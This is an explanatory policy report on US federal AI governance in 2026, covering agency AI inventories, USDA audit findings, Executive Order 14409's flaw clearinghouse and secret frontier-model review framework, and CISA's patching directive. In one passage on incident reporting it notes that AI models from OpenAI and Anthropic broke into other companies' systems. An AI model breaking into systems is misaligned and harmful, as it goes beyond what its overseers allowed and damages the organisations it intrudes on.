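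Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 uses, or 12 percent, as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data. Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, Justice 114, Homeland Security 55 and Energy 29. Health and Human Services (HHS) had only two among its 447 uses. Agencies decided that another 110 uses weren't high-impact, even though they fell into a presumed high-impact category. Many justified this by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision, Wirtschafter told FedScoop.

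Around the April 3 deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the main answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the risk questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
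| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Said it had decommissioned nothing, but listed one high-impact pilot as retired; gave no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabeled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
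| Energy | Relabeled two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| GSA | Reported no terminations; its inventory had no risk levels |
| Justice, Homeland Security, HHS, Commerce, Transportation | Didn't reply and had posted no updated inventory |

Justice, Homeland Security and HHS account for 171 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent. They may have reported to OMB privately, so their silence doesn't prove they missed the deadline. Homeland Security had also been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected the shutdown as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar Biden-era requirements since March 2024.

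The relabeling is harder to judge. Copilot is a general office assistant, and Energy may have been too cautious in first calling it high-impact. But the change removed the duty to apply the safeguards just as that duty took effect, and Energy didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

FedScoop found very few waivers. The Energy Department waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact. None of the agencies in FedScoop's account mentioned an extension. Agencies stopped at least five high-impact uses or returned them to an earlier stage, four at Veterans Affairs and one at State. Labor and NASA also removed or paused uses that did not meet the requirements, but FedScoop doesn't say how many.

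### Blank answers in the inventory

For most high-impact uses, OMB's combined inventory has no information on safeguards. AI Analytics found no answer on pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses (71 percent). Agencies reported that testing was established for 45 and in progress for 82, and they reported an established appeals process for 16. The 71 percent is a share of systems, although the register's introduction gives it as "seven in ten agencies".

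A blank can mean that the agency hasn't done the work, that it didn't have to answer, or that OMB's combined file is out of date. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the nine risk answers only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, so an agency can leave them blank for a pilot or a system in development. Veterans Affairs added its risk answers in a later version of its own inventory. If OMB's file still has the earlier version, the department's 215 uses would account for about two-thirds of the blanks, leaving roughly 100 among the 230 high-impact uses at other agencies.

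Agencies can report 20 common uses of off-the-shelf AI collectively, including drafting documents and managing security controls, instead of giving each its own entry, unless a use is high-impact. If the benefits agency bought its assistant off the shelf and used it only for drafting, the public might learn only that the agency drafts documents with AI. Agencies can also withhold entries when disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy, but not to avoid embarrassment.

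GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service's AI inventory left out several tools that officials said were meant to help build criminal cases. Over a quarter of the inventory's entries didn't explain how the AI use would benefit the agency. An earlier GAO review had found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

### From plan to evidence at the Department of Agriculture

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) shows how far an agency's practice can differ from its documents. It did well on paper. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025), it had a chief AI officer, a strategy, an inventory and a compliance plan, which it sent to OMB in September 2025.

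*USDA AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Alvares, 2025) describes a working system of oversight in which Alvares, the chief AI officer, reviewed every use in the inventory to see whether it was high-impact. USDA had drafted a department-wide AI regulation and expected to publish it that fall. A review board had considered more than 30 proposals for generative AI. Volunteers also tried to break through AI products' guardrails before release and found numerous problems that ordinary testing had missed.

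USDA was still exploring a contract for outside testing. In the meantime, its chief AI officer relied on "evidence and testimonials" from the people leading each AI project. USDA had no waiver criteria of its own, whereas the National Archives allowed waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. USDA also planned to use fiscal 2026 to identify which of its authorized systems contained AI. Alvares cited obstacles including limited funding and staff.

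AI Analytics counted 162 AI uses in USDA's inventory, four of them high-impact. USDA's web page *Super Intelligence Inventory* (2026) dates the inventory files to January 2026, so it lists no update after the April deadline.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, published by the department's Office of Inspector General in May 2026, found that 73 of the 82 operational AI uses in USDA's 2024 inventory went into operation without an authorization to operate (ATO). Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's security database, so seven had both an ATO and complete records. Inspectors used the 2024 inventory because the next one did not come out until January 2026.

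USDA has required an ATO for its computer systems since at least 2014, so this wasn't a failure to keep up with new AI rules. The finding means that management had no assurance that safeguards were in place for the 73 uses. It doesn't prove that the uses were insecure, since some may have had good safeguards that no one had formally approved.

The inspectors also picked eight uses whose descriptions suggested they might be high-impact, and asked for proof that someone had reviewed them. The USDA Office of Inspector General concluded that the chief information officer's office "had not performed or documented its reviews as required", so the reviews may have taken place without being recorded. Because the inspectors chose the eight by judgment, the result can't be generalized to the whole inventory. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the plan's statement that the chief AI officer reviewed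 every use, and it casts doubt on how USDA arrived at only four high-impact uses.

The inspectors could be more definite about policy because officials told them the department hadn't updated or developed any AI policies or procedures. USDA had missed the December 2025 deadlines for updating its policies and writing a generative AI policy, and the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices. It met all four inspected duties that required an appointment or a published document: the chief AI officer, the compliance plan, the strategy and the annual inventory.

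The inspectors blamed USDA for putting AI deployment ahead of security and governance. They also couldn't confirm that the inventory was complete, because it relied entirely on staff reporting their own projects.

HHS, which reports the most AI uses of any agency, will face similar scrutiny. In July, its Office of Inspector General announced an audit of whether the department's AI governance meets federal requirements (*Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

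USDA accepted all four of its inspector general's recommendations. It promised an AI checklist for technology purchases by June 30, 2026, and a regulation requiring an impact assessment for every AI use by September 30. It is due by December 31 to finish reviewing its policies and to have a process for checking the ATOs of systems that contain AI. None of these commitments sets a date for authorizing the 73 uses that were running without an ATO.

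## The June 2026 executive order and its 30- and 60-day deadlines

OMB gave agencies a year to put safeguards on their high-impact AI. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set much shorter deadlines for a different set of tasks. Of its eight duties with deadlines, five were due within 30 days of President Trump's signature on June 2, 2026, and three within 60.

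Trump signed the order after AI models had become good at finding security flaws in software. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) describes one of these models, Anthropic's Mythos, as designed to detect previously unknown flaws. An attacker with such a model could get into a government network before its defenders found the flaw. Most of the order therefore concerns how attackers and defenders use AI, which NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers under *thwart* and *defend*. The order offers little direct help to a benefits agency that wants to secure its own AI assistant.

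| Duty | Responsible | Due | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | The order requires no public report |
| Prioritize the defense of military networks | Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) | July 2 | The order requires no public report |
| Release directives and guidance for civilian networks, and widen access to defensive tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | July 2 | CISA publishes its directives, including BOD 26-04 |
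| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Secretary of the Treasury | July 2 | The White House announced it on July 14, without a count of flaws |
| Determine whether grant programs can fund AI that detects flaws | OMB director | July 2 | The order requires no public report |
| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management director | August 1 | The order requires no public report |
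| Develop a test for "covered frontier models" and set the threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | August 1 | Classified |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with AI developers | August 1 | The White House says it met the deadline but hasn't published the text |

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That duty has no deadline.

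### Network defense, grants and hiring

The Committee on National Security Systems had to "prioritize" the defense of its systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". The Secretary of War got the same instruction for military networks. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, deals with AI on those networks. Neither instruction lists required controls or sets a number of systems to protect, so a single memo could arguably satisfy either.

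The grant review was just as easy to complete. OMB's director had to determine whether any grant program had money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, and finding that none did would complete the review. The Office of Personnel Management had to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the US Tech Force, but Trump set no hiring target.

Outsiders can hardly check whether agencies have carried out these four duties, and an agency that says nothing may still have acted. OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI are easier to audit because an inspector can ask to see a test or an impact assessment.

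CISA had a more concrete duty to release binding operational directives and other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian networks and expand services that use AI for defense. It also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. It is harder to check whether a rural hospital has received a tool than whether a directive exists. Kelley reported on June 11 that officials had considered letting CISA scan agencies' networks with Mythos, but that is still a long way from a working service.

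CISA took on these tasks after losing more than a thousand staff, including experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, put the loss at a third of the workforce and noted that the White House wanted to cut CISA's budget by another $700 million. Acting director Nick Andersen said CISA was ready. In IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), security adviser Lisa Perdelwitz questioned whether it had the capacity to build programs that are "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". The whole order is subject to available appropriations, so signing it gave CISA no new money.

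### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

If ten companies scan the same open-source library with AI, its maintainers may receive ten reports of one flaw while other libraries go unexamined. The order's clearinghouse is meant to prevent this by dividing up the scanning. It is also meant to confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches.

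The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. Treasury may have formed it on time and waited to announce it, since the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and prioritizing vulnerabilities.

The law firm K&L Gates describes how Gold Eagle works in its alert *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It collects reports of flaws that AI has found and passes selected ones to VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center has run since 2020. On VINCE, the people who found a flaw and the vendors who must fix it can work together before the details become public. CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure program, so vendors know the process. The new step is sorting the reports before they reach VINCE.

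Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. As of July 29, the law firm K&L Gates had found no guidance on how companies could take part, but it expected more detail, possibly through CISA directives. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, an alert from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, says the system is not yet available for public use.

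Reports of unpatched flaws need protection because attackers could use them to break in. Companies also had a legal reason to hesitate to share them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can protect companies that share threat information with the government from lawsuits and public-records requests, but when Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorized those protections only through September 30, 2026. K&L Gates also warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform would count as sharing with the government.

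The White House promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures for flaws received, confirmed or fixed. The number received would be the easiest to publish and the least useful, since AI can report flaws much faster than people can repair them. Outsiders would need to know how many confirmed flaws now have a patch, how long each patch took and how many affected organizations have installed it to judge the program. Without those figures, they have only the government's word that Gold Eagle is operating.

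*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. This fits the program's design, since knowing which flaws to fix first is useful to a bank with 500 open flaws and a small security team, but the bank's own staff still have to install the patches.

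### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21. The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a convoluted drafting process that had exposed how conflicted the administration was about AI. Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Several prominent technology executives had also reportedly pushed back. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

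The May draft had a 90-day window for government access to new models, according to *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), from the minor news site Your AI Reference. Industry representatives argued that the longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, which cites Politico. Your AI Reference also mentions concern about competition with China.

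Accounts differ on how much else changed. BGR and SiliconANGLE call the final order scaled back, while *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls it nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Both descriptions could be accurate if the window was the main change.

The industry had a point about 90 days, because developers release new models every few months and a wait that long could use up much of a model's time at the front of the market. But some dangers appear only after long testing, and testers are less likely to find them in 30 days. The order also provides for access for "up to" 30 days, so a developer could offer two days and still be within its terms.

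Under the order, the government's 30-day window comes before the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get it early to strengthen their defenses. News reports often get the end of the window wrong. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, describes it as the period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on October 1 and to everyone on November 1. The window would open around September 1 under the order's wording. If officials counted back from the public release, it would open around October 2, when the banks would already have the model.

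### The bar on mandatory licensing

The order's section on frontier models doesn't authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Trump's stated reason is that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden innovation with too much regulation. There is also a legal reason, since an agency would need authority from Congress to make private developers obtain a license, and a president can't create that authority by executive order.

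This clause is worded more narrowly than K&L Gates's description of it as a prohibition on mandatory licensing. It stops officials from using this section as the basis for a licensing system, but doesn't take away powers they have under other laws. The government used one of those powers in June, when it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls. Forlini reports that this effectively took both models off the market, and that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before they became available.

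A developer that watched this happen might not feel free to decline a "voluntary" review. Conner (2026) called the new arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. That may go too far, because the order gives the government no power to delay a release, even if testers find something alarming. But the order leaves open what officials would do in that case, and they could use the export controls.

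### What companies have seen of the framework

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House wouldn't disclose what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some smaller ones. The officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that attended have mostly had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a September report.

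People briefed on the meetings described the main terms for an August report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either of those conditions.
- Open models, which anyone can download and run, are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
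- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

NIST's control catalog already includes access limits and logs like these. They make sense here because a thief who copied an unreleased model could use it before defenders knew what the model could do.

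The definition is less convincing. Under the order's more precise method, officials test models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark and set a threshold, and the NSA director decides which models cross it. The order doesn't exempt open models or mention other national security risks. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were building a frontier model. OpenAI can ask an official, but a small developer that has never seen the framework may not know it needs to ask.

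Leaving out open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or restrict who uses it, but no one can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters at least as much for open models. But many of them come from China, and the framework relies on companies cooperating because they want the US government's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration was still considering an extension to open models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

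The government got some early access to models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that it worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These cases show that developers will cooperate, but they aren't evidence that the framework works. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

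### How much needs to be secret

Trump's order classifies the benchmark but lets officials share results with developers and researchers as appropriate. Classification makes sense because a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and attackers might learn from the test questions which techniques worry the NSA most. The public can't check whether the test existed by August 1 or whether it measures anything useful, though auditors and members of Congress with the right clearances could.

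The framework is different because the order doesn't classify it. The White House official told Axios that unclassified material doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone. Defenders of the secrecy also cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition from the left and right was asking for publication. Smaller and open-source developers also feared that rules shaped by a handful of large companies would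 entrench closed models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

BGR, whose managing director used to be counsel to Vice President Vance, was more favorable. It argued that a voluntary framework is a workable place to start, even for people who dislike the 30-day window. That is a reasonable defense of making the framework voluntary, but it doesn't explain why the text should be secret. Companies need to trust a voluntary program, and most of them can't read the terms of this one.

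Chilson's distinction between the benchmark and the program seems right. Without revealing the threshold, the White House could publish how many models developers had submitted, how long testers had each one and whether any developer made changes as a result. The framework still wasn't public on October 13, when Conner's article appeared. A framework usually counts as issued once there is a dated text that people can read. This one doesn't meet that test, although the companies at the August meeting are good evidence that it exists.

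Axios also reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. The gap had become obvious after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed three similar break-ins by its models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The U.S. Congress had passed no such law, and AI developers' pledges, such as the September accord, were separate from the framework.

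### The Super Intelligence Force and CISA's role

On October 4, Trump announced on social media a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, and CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that public discussion of the group still left out CISA.

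CISA may have contributed behind the scenes, but its apparent absence is consistent with its earlier role. Before Trump signed the order, CISA had a secondary role in the response to Mythos and similar models, according to two sources in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director led the early calls with industry, and CISA's acting director joined them.

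The order gave CISA a larger role on paper. CISA shares responsibility for the benchmark and the framework, Treasury must consult it on the clearinghouse, and it must get security tools to hospitals, banks and utilities. The task force's announced role overlaps with much of this work. Experts told Geller that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators if CISA wasn't involved.

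The task force changes little for civilian agencies, because CISA's binding directives rest on statute and a coordinating group can't take them over. Companies face more confusion, since a utility that used AI to find a flaw in its control software could plausibly report it to Gold Eagle, to CISA's existing disclosure program or to the task force. In May, before Gold Eagle or the task force existed, an industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA made it harder to know whom to share threat information with.

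The people in charge were also changing. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton took over the White House's AI portfolio in early October (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). In November the White House chose the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to replace National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). Sources said the White House had fired Cairncross after a series of outages (DiMolfetta, *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say*, 2026). The National Cyber Director has a consulting or coordinating role in five of the order's eight dated duties. CISA, which has a role in the same five, still had no permanent director, and doubts were growing about the nominee.

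## Federal orders on patching and logging

In the June executive order, President Trump told CISA to speed up the defense of civilian networks. Eight days later, on June 10, 2026, CISA issued binding operational directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing software flaws, some as short as three days. Less than three weeks before the directive, OMB had replaced its rules on system logs, which help agencies find out whether anyone got in before a flaw was patched.

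Both texts cover civilian federal systems in general, so they apply to the server behind the benefits agency's AI assistant as much as to a payroll database. AI is also part of the reason for the patching order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on unpatched machines. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the patched code, and AI makes that comparison faster.

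### How the directive sorts flaws

The previous rule was simpler. In 2021, CISA's *BOD 22-01* set up the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and told agencies to fix everything on it. Agencies had two weeks for newer flaws and six months for older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security scanning tools. The new directive keeps the catalog but asks four questions about each flaw:

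- **Exposure:** can outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Known exploitation:** is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Automation:** can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- **Impact:** does the attack give total control of the software (or reveal everything on the system), or only partial control?

Of the four questions, only the exposure question is about the machine rather than the flaw. An agency can therefore have a short deadline for a flaw on a public web server and a longer one for the same flaw in an internal copy of the software.

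*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC, gives the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. "Triage" in this table means forensic triage, a check for signs that someone has already broken in.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
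| Not in KEV, internal machine | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed machine | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, internal machine | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| In KEV, exposed machine | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

The directive sets deadlines of 3, 14 and 60 days, but it also includes triage and lets some flaws wait until the machine's next scheduled upgrade or rebuild. Summaries often mention only the deadlines. CERT/CC's introduction gives the number of outcomes as four but lists five.

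An agency's deadline for patching a flaw depends on which answers are "yes", although CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes it as depending on how many are. A flaw whose only "yes" is the KEV listing gets 14 days. If the only "yes" is exposure or automation, it gets 60 days, and if the only serious answer is total control, it can wait for the upgrade. The KEV listing matters most, because every listed flaw has a deadline of 14 days or less, and an unlisted flaw on an internal machine gets at least 60.

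Tenable's guide also wrongly says that a listed flaw giving attackers total control always requires a fix within three days and forensic triage. If the machine is internal and attackers can't automate the attack, the deadline is 14 days and no triage is required. An agency that followed the guide would still be safe, but its forensic staff would waste time on machines that didn't need them.

The directive lets agencies defer low-risk work on many flaws, as CISA says, but it also creates some new work. The two directives it replaced covered flaws in the KEV catalog and systems reachable from the internet, so they did not apply to an unlisted flaw on an internal machine. Such a flaw now has a 60-day deadline if attackers can automate the attack.

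### Who answers the four questions

The agency has to work out exposure itself, because CISA can't see the layout of every internal network. CISA says it publishes answers to the other three questions for every flaw with a CVE number, a public identifier.

In June, CISA had answers on automation and impact for only 45.8 percent of CVEs, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Agencies have to judge the rest for themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers, so he has a reason to draw attention to the gap.

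The missing answers can change a deadline by weeks. Suppose the benefits agency finds an unlisted flaw on a public server. It has 60 days to fix the flaw if attackers can't automate the attack and would gain only partial control, but three days if they can automate it and would gain total control. An analyst who guesses wrong could leave the server vulnerable for eight weeks longer than the directive allows.

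A system's patching deadline can change after the agency has made its plan. *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*, an Inside Privacy post by lawyers at Covington, notes that taking a system off the internet can change its deadline. A new KEV listing can suddenly shorten it.

### The Ivanti Sentry flaw, hour by hour

The first hard case came a day after the directive. Ivanti Sentry is a gateway between an organization's mobile devices and its internal systems, such as email. On June 9, Ivanti published an advisory about CVE-2026-10520, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the gateway. The next day, the security firm watchTowr published a working example of the attack, according to Rapid7 (2026). CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on June 11 and set a due date of Sunday, June 14, according to a copy of the entry in CVE Reference's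 *CVE-2026-10520* (2026).

The due date matches the table:

- **Exposure:** this depends on the agency. According to SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability*, the attack works on publicly exposed gateways in certain configurations.
- **Known exploitation:** yes, from June 11.
- **Automation:** almost certainly yes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-10520*, the official record of the flaw, rates the attack as low in complexity and says that it works over a network without a login or any action by a user. Rapid7 called exploitation trivial.
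- **Impact:** total, because the attacker's commands run as root, the account with full control of the machine.

Agencies had three days to patch a gateway with this flaw and also had to triage it, whether it was exposed to the internet or internal. Taking the gateway off the internet therefore didn't give an agency more time, as it would have for most other serious flaws. Disconnecting it was still a good idea because it would keep most attackers out while staff worked on the patch.

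Under the table, an exposed gateway already had a three-day deadline before June 11, because attackers could automate the attack and gain total control. The listing added only the triage for an exposed gateway, but it cut the deadline for an internal gateway from 60 days to three.

CISA's implementation guidance, which it had published only the day before, recommends a schedule for the three days. The table below uses Inside Privacy's account of that schedule and assumes, for illustration, that CISA listed the flaw at noon.

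| Hours after listing | Time | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | By 2 p.m. Thursday | Decide whether the flaw needs triage, call in the response team, work out which systems could be affected, and set up communications that don't depend on those systems |
| 2 to 24 | By noon Friday | Save the contents of memory and other data that would disappear if the machine lost power, then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 | 6 p.m. Thursday to noon Friday | Contain the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting an intruder |
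| 24 to 48 | By noon Saturday | Look for unauthorized access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 | By noon Sunday | Write a report with a timeline, findings and next steps, and decide whether to escalate |

The sequence matters because installing a patch often requires restarting the machine, which wipes its memory. If an intruder's program was running only in memory, patching first could erase the best evidence of the break-in. But the gateway remains open to attack while staff save the evidence.

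The schedule also leaves out some work. The agency first has to know that it owns a Sentry gateway, and it may need to test the patch and warn staff that their phones will temporarily lose email. The deadlines run in calendar days, including weekends and holidays, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). If the listing came at noon, the second half of the three days would fall on a weekend.

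Forensic triage is the least clear part of the job. According to IANS Research, CISA is vague about what it includes, though it will probably involve searching logs for known signs of an attack. That could take one analyst an afternoon, or a team several days if the search finds any.

Ivanti disputed the flaw's urgency. According to SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots*, the company said the attacks had hit only honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. That is weaker evidence than a break-in at a real organization, but CISA was right not to wait for one. Attackers who hit a decoy are probably trying real gateways too, and by then anyone could download the working attack.

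It is less clear how binding the June 14 date was. Agencies had to immediately set up a process for fixing KEV flaws, but they had 180 days to start meeting the deadlines in the table. CISA still listed a three-day deadline in the catalog. An agency that finished on June 20 missed the listed date but could argue that the three-day rule did not yet apply.

### What agencies must have ready by December 7

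| Due | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update their patching policies, set up a process for KEV flaws, and let CISA scan their public addresses |
| 60 days (August 9) | Have processes that can support the new deadlines |
| 180 days (December 7, 2026) | Meet the deadlines in the table, and continuously identify and tag every machine that outsiders can reach |

FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval program for cloud services, lists the second date as August 7, but 60 days from June 10 is August 9.

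The rest of the system depends on this tagging. If the benefits agency doesn't know that a contractor opened its test server to the internet last month, it will give that server's flaws the wrong deadline. Agencies must also confirm their public addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter, according to CISA (2026). Those that don't report automatically to CISA's monitoring dashboard must send CISA a list of reachable machines every seven days, IANS Research says.

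CISA thinks the deadlines are realistic. Chris Butera, a senior CISA cybersecurity official, told reporters that CISA had discussed them with a few agencies beforehand. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for an upgrade. Butera expected the deferrals to free up time for the urgent patches.

The argument makes sense, but it is based on one agency, and 1 percent can still be a lot of work. An agency with 100,000 unpatched flaws across its machines would have 1,000 urgent ones. One patch might fix hundreds of them, or each might need its own test.

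Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to come up often and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. The Ivanti catalog entry covers that case with an instruction to stop using the product if no mitigation is available. That would be a drastic step for a gateway that carries an agency's email.

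In the announcement, CISA officials cited a Verizon report that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days, far longer than the three-day deadline. Verizon's figures cover organizations in general, not just federal agencies, which may well be faster than the average company because they were already under orders to fix these flaws.

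Beardsley was right that three-day deadlines would be common, at least among flaws in CISA's catalog. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, a tracker built from that catalog, shows 13 flaws due between November 30 and December 17, seven of them with three-day deadlines. Butera's 1 percent is consistent with this because it was a share of all the flaws at an agency, most of which never reach the catalog.

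Deadlines counted in calendar days can also require staff to work over holidays and weekends. On November 25, the day before Thanksgiving, CISA listed at least four flaws that were due that Saturday. On the Friday after the holiday, it listed three more, due on Monday. In October, it gave agencies until a Thursday to deal with flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, according to an article published that Tuesday (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

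None of this shows how many agencies fixed the flaws in time. The best public evidence on readiness is still what officials and outside experts said in June, before agencies had time to prepare. CISA should know more from its dashboard and scans, but IANS Research warns that the dashboard depends on the quality of the data agencies send. Many agencies had also blocked the addresses CISA scans from, so the directive told them to remove the blocks at once.

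On Friday, December 4, CISA listed three flaws, one in a Microsoft cloud service and two in identity software from Ping Identity, and gave agencies until Monday, December 7, to fix them. The policy deadline falls on the same day, and an agency could have every policy in place by then without having fixed any of the flaws.

### Cloud providers and contractors

An agency remains responsible for patching even when someone else runs its system. The directive covers cloud services whether or not FedRAMP has certified them, which IANS Research considers unusually onerous. FedRAMP certification is supposed to save each agency from checking a provider's security itself.

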